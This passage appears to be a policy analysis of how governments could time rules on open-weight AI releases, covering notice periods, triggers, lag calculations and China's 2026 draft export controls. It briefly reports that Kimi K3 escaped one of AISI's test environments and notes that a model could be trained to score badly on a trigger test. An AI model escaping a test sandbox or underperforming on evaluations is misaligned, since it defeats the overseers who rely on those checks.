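An announcement gives officials much less time than the open-closed lag, but they then know which developer will release the next model and roughly when. They may also be able to test it before anyone can download it.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. A Hugging Face page showed a countdown to the release, and people could sign up for an email when the files were ready to download. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirmed on 27 July that the weights were on Hugging Face, 11 days after the launch. Seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter. The notice had given hosts and downloaders time to prepare too, which probably shortened the spread time.

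AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, seven days after the launch and four days before the weights came out. This was much earlier than usual. For GLM-5.2, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public, and published the results on 17 July.

The two institutes could run only some of their hacking tests before the release because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They still learned that K3 was better than GLM-5.2, well short of the best closed models, and willing to help with attacks. If they had found something alarming, a government would have had four days to decide what to do and persuade or compel a company in China to stop the release.

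Z.ai gave notice before releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the danger the model posed. It announced the model on Friday 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

The planned two-week wait would have ended on 28 August, but Interconnects' index of open models dates the release to 4 September, 21 days after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that during the wait, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would make cyber threats grow much faster.

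| Model | Announcement or first hosted access | Weights published | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 21 days |

The GLM-5.2 dates come from Digital Applied (2026), which notes that Z.ai first offered the model to subscribers of its coding service without publishing any test results. The notice got longer with each release, but three models from two companies are too few to call that a trend. Some releases may give testers no access before the weights come out. NVIDIA, for example, began hosting DeepSeek-V4-Pro only on the day its weights were released.

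Developers choose how much notice to give, and no law required Moonshot or Z.ai to announce anything. If governments began using the notice period to block releases, a developer could upload the weights before announcing the model.

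## When should a rule be triggered?

A government has to start on a rule early enough to finish it before the first dangerous open-weight release. If it can issue an order within days, it can wait until a closed model shows the dangerous capability. If a rule takes six months, starting at that point may be too late, and if a law takes two years, the government has to start based on a forecast. But forecasts are often wrong, and a restriction still has drawbacks if the danger never appears.

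### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the condition that puts a rule into effect or, if nobody has written the rule yet, prompts officials to start writing it. The earliest kind is a forecast, such as when the trend in AI models' hacking skills suggests that a dangerous model is a year away. Officials might also use a fact the developer knows before anyone can test the model, such as its size.

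China's commerce and science ministries proposed some triggers of this kind in October 2026, in draft export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights and a global top-ten rank on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size threshold. Developers choose a model's size before training it, so officials could learn the size very early. A model usually gets a leaderboard rank only after outsiders have used it, and by then its weights may be public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model is not a physical item.

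The next possible trigger is a closed model showing the capability. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended in July 2024 that the government watch for this. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, treats the abilities of closed models as a leading indicator of what open-weight models will be able to do, and calls the lag between them the "policymaking runway". It also proposes independent or government audits of closed models that are ahead of the best open ones.

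Officials or developers can also test an open-weight model before its release. In 2025 OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model to perform malicious tasks and compared it with open and closed models that people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. Testing the model itself removes the need to guess what it can do, but leaves little time. OpenAI delayed its own release to run more tests, but a government that learned of a model from its announcement would have had between 3 and 21 days for the three Chinese releases described earlier.

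The last possible trigger is harm after an open-weight model's release, when a rule can only stop later models. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. An attack by a user of a closed model, however, could alert officials months before an open-weight equivalent comes out.

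The table shows how much time each trigger leaves. R is the response time, L is the open-closed lag, and F is the time from the officials' forecast to the closed model's release.

| Trigger | Time before the open release | Can a rule beat that release? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | F + L | Yes, if R is at most F + L |
| Capability shown in a closed model | L | Yes, if R is at most L |
| Capability measured in an unreleased open-weight model | Days or weeks, unless the developer waits longer | Only if the government can already stop the release |
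| Harm after release | None | No, but it can beat a later release |

Forecasts, closed-model results and tests of unreleased models are all anticipatory triggers, because officials can act on them before the dangerous weights are public.

### Comparing response time with the lag

If officials start work on a rule when a closed model shows the capability, the rule will be in time only if R is at most L. Otherwise, they have to start R − L earlier. The table applies this to three response speeds, using lags of four and seven months.

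| Response | R | If L is 4 months | If L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to one company | 3 days | 3.9 months to spare | 6.9 months to spare |
| Fast rule | 6 months | Start 2 months before the closed model | 1 month to spare |
| Law | 24 months | Start 20 months before the closed model | Start 17 months before the closed model |

Only for the six-month rule does the exact lag determine whether it is early or late. An order is early and a two-year law is late with either lag, so a better estimate would move a legislature's latest start date by a few months at most.

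The response time R includes the time it takes to detect a capability. If nobody tests a closed model for hacking skills until two months after its launch, the six-month rule takes eight months in total, longer than even the seven-month lag. The order has far more room for such a delay, but it could still fail if a court overturns it or a foreign developer ignores it.

Starting work on a law twenty months before the closed model exists would be politically difficult, because no model available then would come close to having the skill legislators were debating whether to ban. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months. If that rate held, the best models at that point could complete tasks only about one-eleventh as long as those the closed model could later complete.

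### Allowing for an uncertain release date

These calculations treat the lag as a known number. If officials plan for the average lag, about half of releases will come sooner than they expect. They can instead choose an acceptable chance of being late and start early enough to stay below it.

Suppose the release date follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

latest start = μ − zσ − R

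Here z depends on the accepted chance of being late. It is 0 for a 50 per cent chance, 0.67 for 25 per cent, 1.28 for 10 per cent and 1.64 for 5 per cent. For illustration, the next table assumes an average lag of 5.5 months and a standard deviation of 2 months, so about two-thirds of open releases come between 3.5 and 7.5 months after the closed model.

| Accepted chance of being late | Three-day order | Six-month rule | Two-year law |
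|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 months after | 0.5 months before | 18.5 months before |
| 25% | 4.1 months after | 1.8 months before | 19.8 months before |
| 10% | 2.8 months after | 3.1 months before | 21.1 months before |
| 5% | 2.1 months after | 3.8 months before | 21.8 months before |

Start dates are measured from the day the closed model shows the capability. For every instrument, cutting the chance of being late from 50 to 5 per cent means starting 3.3 months earlier. That is a small addition for a law that takes two years to make. For a rule that takes six months, regulators would have to act on a forecast and start almost four months before the closed model shows the capability, instead of at about the same time.

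The figures for early starts understate how early officials must start, because officials who start before the closed model exists have to forecast its date as well as the lag. If the closed model's date has a standard deviation of 6 months and its error is independent of the lag's, the combined standard deviation is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 months. To keep the chance of being late at 10 per cent, legislators would then have to start the two-year law 26.6 months before the closed model's expected date, instead of 21.1.

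The start date depends only on the chance of an unusually early release. If a forecaster now thinks the release might take three years instead of one, but the chance of a release within four months is unchanged, the new forecast gives officials no reason to wait.

Mythos Preview shows how hard this is. A six-month rule started on 7 April 2026, when outsiders first got the model, would have taken effect in early October, about a month before the earliest date in the forecast that allows for Mythos Preview's unusual lead. But officials could not have used that forecast then, because Epoch's estimate of the lead also used a model released later in April. Using the ordinary four-month lag, they would have expected an open-weight equivalent in early August and might have decided that the rule was pointless. If GLM-5.3, released on 4 September, turned out to match Mythos Preview, the rule would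 have been a month late.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by releasing models on a timetable. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around, and its proposed schedule would help regulators as well as customers. If the standard deviation fell from 2 months to half a month, the margin needed for a 5 per cent chance of being late would fall from 3.3 months to 0.8. But the schedule would not cover Chinese developers, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

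### What acting early costs

Restricting a release early is worthwhile if

p × A > C

where p is the probability of a dangerous release, A is the harm the rule would avert if that release were coming, and C is the expected cost of the restriction. A is usually much smaller than the total harm, because some attackers would find another tool and some developers would be outside the rule's reach.

Nobody has measured these quantities for any proposed rule, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous release that would cause $20 billion of harm, and a rule would prevent 30 per cent of that harm, or $6 billion. The rule's expected benefit is $600 million. If the rule costs $400 million, acting early is worth $200 million on average. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous release falls below 6.7 per cent.

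That compares acting early with doing nothing, but officials can also wait until a closed model shows the capability. Waiting saves them the cost of the restriction in the nine cases out of ten where the danger never appears. The drawback is a probability q that the rule is late. If a late rule averts nothing and costs just as much, waiting is worth

p × [(1 − q) × A − C]

and acting on the forecast is better if

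p × q × A > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected loss from being late, and the right side is the expected loss from a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. With the numbers above, acting on the forecast is better only if q exceeds 60 per cent.

If officials wait, the bell curve for the lag gives a q of less than 1 per cent for the three-day order, 60 per cent for the six-month rule and almost 100 per cent for the two-year law. The table shows the average net value of each choice in millions of dollars, assuming that a rule started on a forecast is always ready in time.

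| Assumption | Act on the forecast | Wait, then issue an order | Wait, then make a six-month rule | Wait, then pass a two-year law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | +200 | +560 | +200 | −40 |
| Probability of 5% | −100 | +280 | +100 | −20 |
| Probability of 20% | +800 | +1,120 | +400 | −80 |
| Rule averts 15% of the harm | −100 | +260 | +80 | −40 |
| Harm of $100 billion | +2,600 | +2,950 | +1,160 | −40 |
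| Restriction costs $1 billion | −400 | +500 | +140 | −100 |

On these assumptions, waiting and then issuing an order is always best, because officials impose the restriction only when the danger is real and are almost never late. For a government whose fastest instrument takes six months, acting on the forecast and waiting are equally good with the starting numbers. Doubling the probability of a dangerous release to 20 per cent makes acting early twice as valuable as waiting, while halving it to 5 per cent makes acting early worse than doing nothing. Experts could easily disagree about this probability by more than that.

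The cost is just as uncertain. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says open-weight models benefit industries across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). NTIA warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment and skilled workers to countries with looser rules. It expected restrictions on particular classes of models to cost less than broad ones. In the formula, a narrower rule lowers C, but it also lowers A if the dangerous model is in a class that officials left out.

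Writing a rule is much less burdensome than applying it, because a rule mostly doesn't affect developers and users until it binds them. A government can therefore write the rule based on a forecast and apply it only after the danger appears in a closed model, which is how conditional rules are meant to work.

### Waiting for evidence of added risk

Many defenders of open weights want governments to act on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are in a library. Restricting it would take away its benefits without making anyone much safer.

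Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
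5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to measure how much open models add to the risk of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about open models had often examined different steps of assessing that risk.

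NTIA adopted the same standard a few months later. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and that a ban would stop researchers from collecting the evidence the government needed. It said the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report.

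NTIA said that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, and it wanted officials to choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses in advance rather than wait for harm. Under its sample plan for weapons, officials would assess how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing.

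A plan like this could be fast enough if officials test closed models and have an instrument that takes less time than the lag. The US government had neither the staff nor the systems in 2024, as NTIA admitted. Gathering evidence also adds to the response time. If the six steps take three months and the rule takes another six months, the response takes nine months, longer than both the four-month and the seven-month lag.

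Marginal risk is also hard to measure before release because it depends on who can use the closed model. If the public can already get a closed model to write exploits, an open-weight equivalent adds less danger. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview at first, so publishing an equivalent then would have added much more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

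Critics also object that the comparison changes with every release. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says regulators must decide how much total risk is tolerable before they measure additions to it. Suppose each release makes a certain attack 5 per cent more likely than the last one did. Each addition looks minor, but fifteen releases more than double the risk. The report adds that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve, so the total does not have to rise.

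OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show why a fixed limit might be useful. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, so gpt-oss added little by comparison. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which a comparison between models would not reveal. One test does not establish that any of these models could help a beginner make a weapon.

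*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls OpenAI's standard a "moving target" and notes that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. Under a pure marginal-risk standard, one careless release makes it easier to justify all the later ones.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They say that people protecting the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used such demands to delay regulation. Those precedents don't show that the danger from open weights is real. Their first aim is to make governments look for evidence, and they propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Governments that looked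 sooner could take less time to detect a risk.

### Restricting by tiers before release

Another group would match the restrictions on each model to its danger before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a version written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. It sorts models into three zones:

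| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Staged release, access for approved users, or hosted access while testing continues |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended or postponed until the developer reassesses the model |

Developers would test the most dangerous version of their model that a well-resourced attacker could make, as well as the version they intend to publish. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers of closed models keep control of them after release.

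A lower threshold can also provide more time. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete 20-hour hacking tasks, and officials start making a rule when a closed model can complete 10-hour tasks. At Lyptus's doubling rate, that gives officials an extra 5.7 months. With a four-month lag, they have 9.7 months in total, enough to make a rule that takes six months. If the threshold also blocked publication, developers would have to withhold models in the 10-to-20-hour range that might have been harmless.

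Marginal risk still matters in this approach. Models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most demanding tests and outside audits, while those well below it would get only light checks. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the thresholds periodically to account for accumulated risk.

The timing works well if the tiers exist before the developer finishes the model. Nobody has to write a rule at that point, so the response takes only as long as testing and deciding. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 this way, but it did so voluntarily and had a commercial interest in looking responsible. A developer that skips the tests can publish a red-zone model without breaking any law.

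A model can also pass its tests and become dangerous later, because people keep finding better ways to train and use the weights they have. Lower thresholds provide some protection against this, but nobody knows how much lower they need to be.

In June 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory independent testing of models above a computing threshold, with government power to block those that fail, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. In July he again called for mandatory tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Regulators can use a computing threshold to identify a model before training ends, which leaves time to arrange the tests, but the threshold would not cover a dangerous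 model trained with less computing.

Amodei's main example is biology. In his statement for Anthropic, he worries that capable models might quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. He presents this as a question for testing. If he is right, waiting until a released model causes harm before triggering a rule would be especially bad for biological risks, because neither the rule nor the defences could be ready in time.

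### Blocking only on extraordinary evidence

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, would allow publication by default. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), he argues that rules should apply to whoever controls each decision. Model developers would be responsible for testing, hosting sites for showing where files came from, product builders for limiting what a model can do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

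He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or website. He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had met this standard, though he believed one eventually would.

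Other defenders of open weights add that restrictions have dangers of their own. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes an industry letter of 24 July that 235 companies had signed by early August. The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Interconnects warns that a general ban in one country would move open-weight development elsewhere and end that country's influence over it. It prefers monitoring narrow skills such as hacking, and regulating them if necessary. It also estimates that open-weight models take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and calls this delay a good balance between safety and openness. AISI later estimated a delay of 4 to 7 months for hacking, which leaves much less time.

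Buytaert's standard can be met before a disaster happens. Tests of a closed model could supply clear evidence that an open-weight equivalent would be dangerous, months before one exists. But if it takes three months to collect enough evidence to satisfy a sceptical official, and the open-weight equivalent arrives four months after the closed model, the government has one month left, which is enough time to issue an order but not a rule.

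It also becomes harder to answer yes to his second question once anyone publishes an equivalent model, because blocking the next one then does little to reduce access. The extraordinary evidence therefore has to be ready before the first dangerous release. A government that can issue an order in days could meet this standard in time, but one that needs two years to pass a law would in practice never block the first release.

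## How could conditional rules act faster?

A government can respond faster if it does the slow work before it needs the rule. Officials can write a rule in advance and attach a trigger that puts it into effect. They can impose an interim duty while they draft the final rule, or issue a temporary control that lapses unless they confirm it. They can also make developers wait a fixed time between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

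In October 2026, China imposed an interim rule on exports of advanced AI. The rule took effect the day the government announced it, but it only required developers to register. According to Chinese state media, two developers completed open-source releases under the rule within a week.

### Writing the rule before the danger appears

A pre-written rule takes rule-making out of the response time. It also shortens compliance, because developers have already read the text.

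Suppose a government wants to stop developers from publishing models that can take control of a web browser. After public comment, an agency adopts a rule that bars the publication of any model that scores above a set level on a named test, but the rule has no effect until a closed model reaches that level. Meanwhile, a government institute such as CAISI tests each leading closed model. When one reaches the level, an official publishes a signed certificate with the test results, and the rule binds developers the next day. Writing the rule might still take four years, the average in GAO's case studies, but those years would pass before any model was dangerous.

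The institute has to run the tests itself, because the official should not rely on a developer's own results. A company that sells access to a closed model would benefit if its high score kept free competitors off the market. If a high score also brought restrictions on its own model, the company would have a reason to score badly.

Developers could challenge the rule in court before anything triggers it, when a delay would do little harm. After certification, an appeal would only have to decide whether the tests were sound. A technical panel might do that in two weeks while the rule stays in force. The rule could end on a fixed date, or earlier if the institute finds that an equivalent open-weight model is already public.

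This design gives officials less room to act arbitrarily than the secret letters to Anthropic did, because they set the duties before they know whose model will trigger them. They could still abuse the certificate, which is a good reason to publish the results it is based on.

A single test makes a poor trigger because it can go out of date, as CyberGym may have done when leading models approached its maximum score, and because a developer can train a model to do badly on it. Using several tests helps, but the results depend heavily on how many tests must flag a model to trigger the rule. Suppose each of three tests wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent.

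| Condition for triggering the rule | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags the model | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two tests flag it | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three tests flag it | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring two of the three tests gives fewer errors of both kinds than one test alone. In practice the errors would not be independent. If the testers give a model too little time or guidance, it will probably do badly on all three, so the true share of missed dangers would be higher.

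### China's Announcement No. 48

An interim duty applies to developers from the day officials publish a draft rule, long before the final text exists. Because publishing the draft triggers the duty, nobody has to certify that a model is dangerous.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*; China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

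Since 16 October, companies have had to register in an online system before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This applies if they sell the technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and it includes exports already under way. They must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and for how much money. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

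In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry explained that companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. That was hard for developers of open-weight models, because the announcement does not mention publishing weights as a reason to register. However, the form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. On 20 November, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the duty to register was in force, but that both the technologies and the activities it covered were still unsettled.

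The announcement provides no way to appeal the duty. It also lets the ministry add new reasons to register by issuing a notice, which gives officials a lot of discretion. The duty ends when the revised catalogue takes effect, but the announcement gives no date for that, so a provisional measure could last for years. An expiry date, for example after six months, would solve this by making officials finish the rule or explain why they needed longer.

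The catalogue was still a draft after comments closed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on 3 December, describes it as a consultation draft. By that date, the registration duty had been in force for 48 days.

### Which models the draft would cover

The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm. One of the licence requirements applies to the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. It covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten.

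The computing threshold currently has no effect on Chinese models. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. They used this little partly because of a lack of chips and partly because many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token.

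Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for instance, has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 71 billion of them at a time, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

On this estimate, Qwen4-Max would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 235 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

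ChinaTalk counts four models released since mid-2024 that meet the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. But developers choose how many weights a model has, so they could avoid the licence by staying just below two trillion. A developer's models could also fall below the threshold without any intent to avoid the licence. None of Z.ai's models had two trillion weights in October, although GLM-5.3 was among the open-weight models that caused the most concern about hacking.

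The ranking condition partly makes up for this, because a developer that shrinks its model may still rank in the top ten. Since any one condition is enough, using several makes the draft harder to evade but also makes false alarms more likely.

The ranking is also vague. The draft refers to leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations without naming any, and ChinaTalk points out that these organisations often disagree. A model can qualify by being in the top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other measures. With one list for each of the five named measures, up to 50 models could qualify. Some weak models would need a licence because they were popular, and other models would need one because they were unusually safe.

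Akin adds that a model's rank counts at the time of export. A developer might therefore need a licence one week but not the next if competitors released better models in between. Officials could fix much of this by naming the lists, setting a date on which ranks count and publishing the reasons for each decision.

One advantage of a ranking over fixed numbers is that it keeps up with the technology. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If models of that size become common, a threshold of two trillion will cover many that are far from the frontier. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but someone must first recognize that they are outdated.

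Two other entries in the draft deal with hacking directly. One would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology reaches certain performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The other would require a licence for AI technology that helps find software flaws. A general-purpose model might be able to do both, and the ban would matter more to its developer because the developer could not apply for a licence.

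### How the draft treats open weights

The draft excludes AI technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers, so it would not affect weights that people can already download. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through an app or API, because those customers don't receive the technology, but putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

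Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time would also count as an export, but the ministry proposes to license it automatically. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes this as letting exports proceed on registration. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by Shivam, said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

An ordinary licence has two stages, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Local officials have 30 business days to decide whether the company may negotiate with a foreign customer, and after the contract is signed, the ministry has 15 business days to decide on the licence itself. Together these stages can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. The procedure also suits open-weight releases badly, because the developer has no particular customer and signs no contract.

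An automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release but no time to test the model. They could gain time by moving a worrying application to the ordinary licensing process, if the final rule allows it. This would help them delay a dangerous model, but it would also make it easy to punish a company for other reasons. If officials published their criteria and explained each decision in writing, it would be easier to tell whether a delay was about safety.

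### The rush to publish

Excluding public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk warns that companies may rush out models that would exceed the thresholds. A developer with a three-trillion-weight model might cancel two months of safety testing to avoid needing a licence, in which case the draft would have made the release more dangerous.

Developers' incentive to publish early depends on how burdensome they expect the licence to be. If they expect automatic approval, they have little reason to hurry, but the rule also gives the government little control. If they expect a nine-week review or a refusal, the rule gives the government more control but gives them a stronger reason to publish early.

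The usual answer to this problem is to make the rule effective immediately. China's interim duty started on the day of the announcement, so no developer could use the comment period to avoid registering. However, a developer that registered could still publish before the licence requirement began. To remove the incentive to publish early completely, the interim duty would have to be as strict as the final rule. Developers would then have to obey a rule that nobody outside the government had had a chance to correct.

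A pre-written rule can also cause developers to rush releases. They can follow the test scores of closed models, and if the scores approach the trigger, they may publish while they still can. Officials could set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous, so that a rushed model would be less harmful, but that would mean earlier restrictions on models that might have been safe.

### What Chinese developers did next

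A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in making the process look easy, but the report suggests that registration takes no more than a few days.

Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in mid-November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

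Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The company promised to release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

The Qwen4-Max dates in the table come from TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The Moonshot and Tencent dates are approximate and come from news reports linked in Сизов (2026), *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.

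| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights for safety work | 63 before |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft and registration begins | 0 |
| By 22 October | DeepSeek and MiniMax register and complete releases | 6 after |
| About 23 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 after |
| About 4 November | Tencent launches Hy4 | 19 after |
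| 11 November | Alibaba begins a limited preview of Qwen4-Max | 26 after |
| 15 November | Comments close | 30 after |
| 16 November | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max generally, without weights | 31 after |

The timing is only weak evidence that the draft caused the change. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology gave developers a clear reason to reduce their models' hacking skills, and three large companies did so within about a month, but some of the work probably began before 16 October.

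Alibaba filtered its training data to remove offensive hacking skills while keeping defensive ones, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Mint. If Alibaba filtered the data before the main training, it had to choose the data months before the November preview. Moonshot launched its model a week after the draft. That was enough time to add a filter or train the model a little further, but not to retrain a large model.

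The companies may have known about the draft before it was published, though. The ministry said it had heard major companies' views before publishing it. An early version could therefore have influenced decisions that seem too early to be responses to the public announcement.

Developers also had other reasons to be careful. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had escaped from one of AISI's test environments, which was embarrassing for Moonshot. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months, and China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards. Two months before the draft, Z.ai decided to delay GLM-5.3, so at least one Chinese developer had started to hold back without it.

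Informal pressure is another possibility, since an official could have influenced a company in a private conversation at any time. In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and that hacking threats to China's own interests might persuade it to do so.

Alibaba could have decided to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights very late, so that decision fits the draft's timing better than the filtering of the training data does. However, the draft gave Alibaba little legal reason to withhold them. Publishing the weights before the catalogue took effect would have required registration at most, and the proposed licence for publishing them later was automatic. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to make customers pay for its best model, and it had kept Qwen3-Max closed before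 the draft existed. The draft may have contributed to the decision, but no public evidence shows that Alibaba would otherwise have released the weights.

### A temporary control that lapses

A temporary control lets officials act on evidence that would be too weak for a permanent rule. They can decide sooner and leave the rule-making for later.

Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can attack a hospital's network. The head of the responsible agency orders the developer to keep the weights private for 90 days, gives it the test results and publishes the reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A second group of testers then repeats the tests. If a minister doesn't confirm the order by day 90, it lapses and the developer may release the weights. The developer can appeal in the meantime, but the law would need to give the court a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, or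 the order would expire before most appeals were decided.

American law already allows temporary controls in other fields. The Drug Enforcement Administration can put a new drug under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice. These controls last two years, with a possible third year, while the agency goes through the ordinary process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can give a technology a temporary export classification that takes effect on publication and lasts a year unless BIS extends or replaces it.

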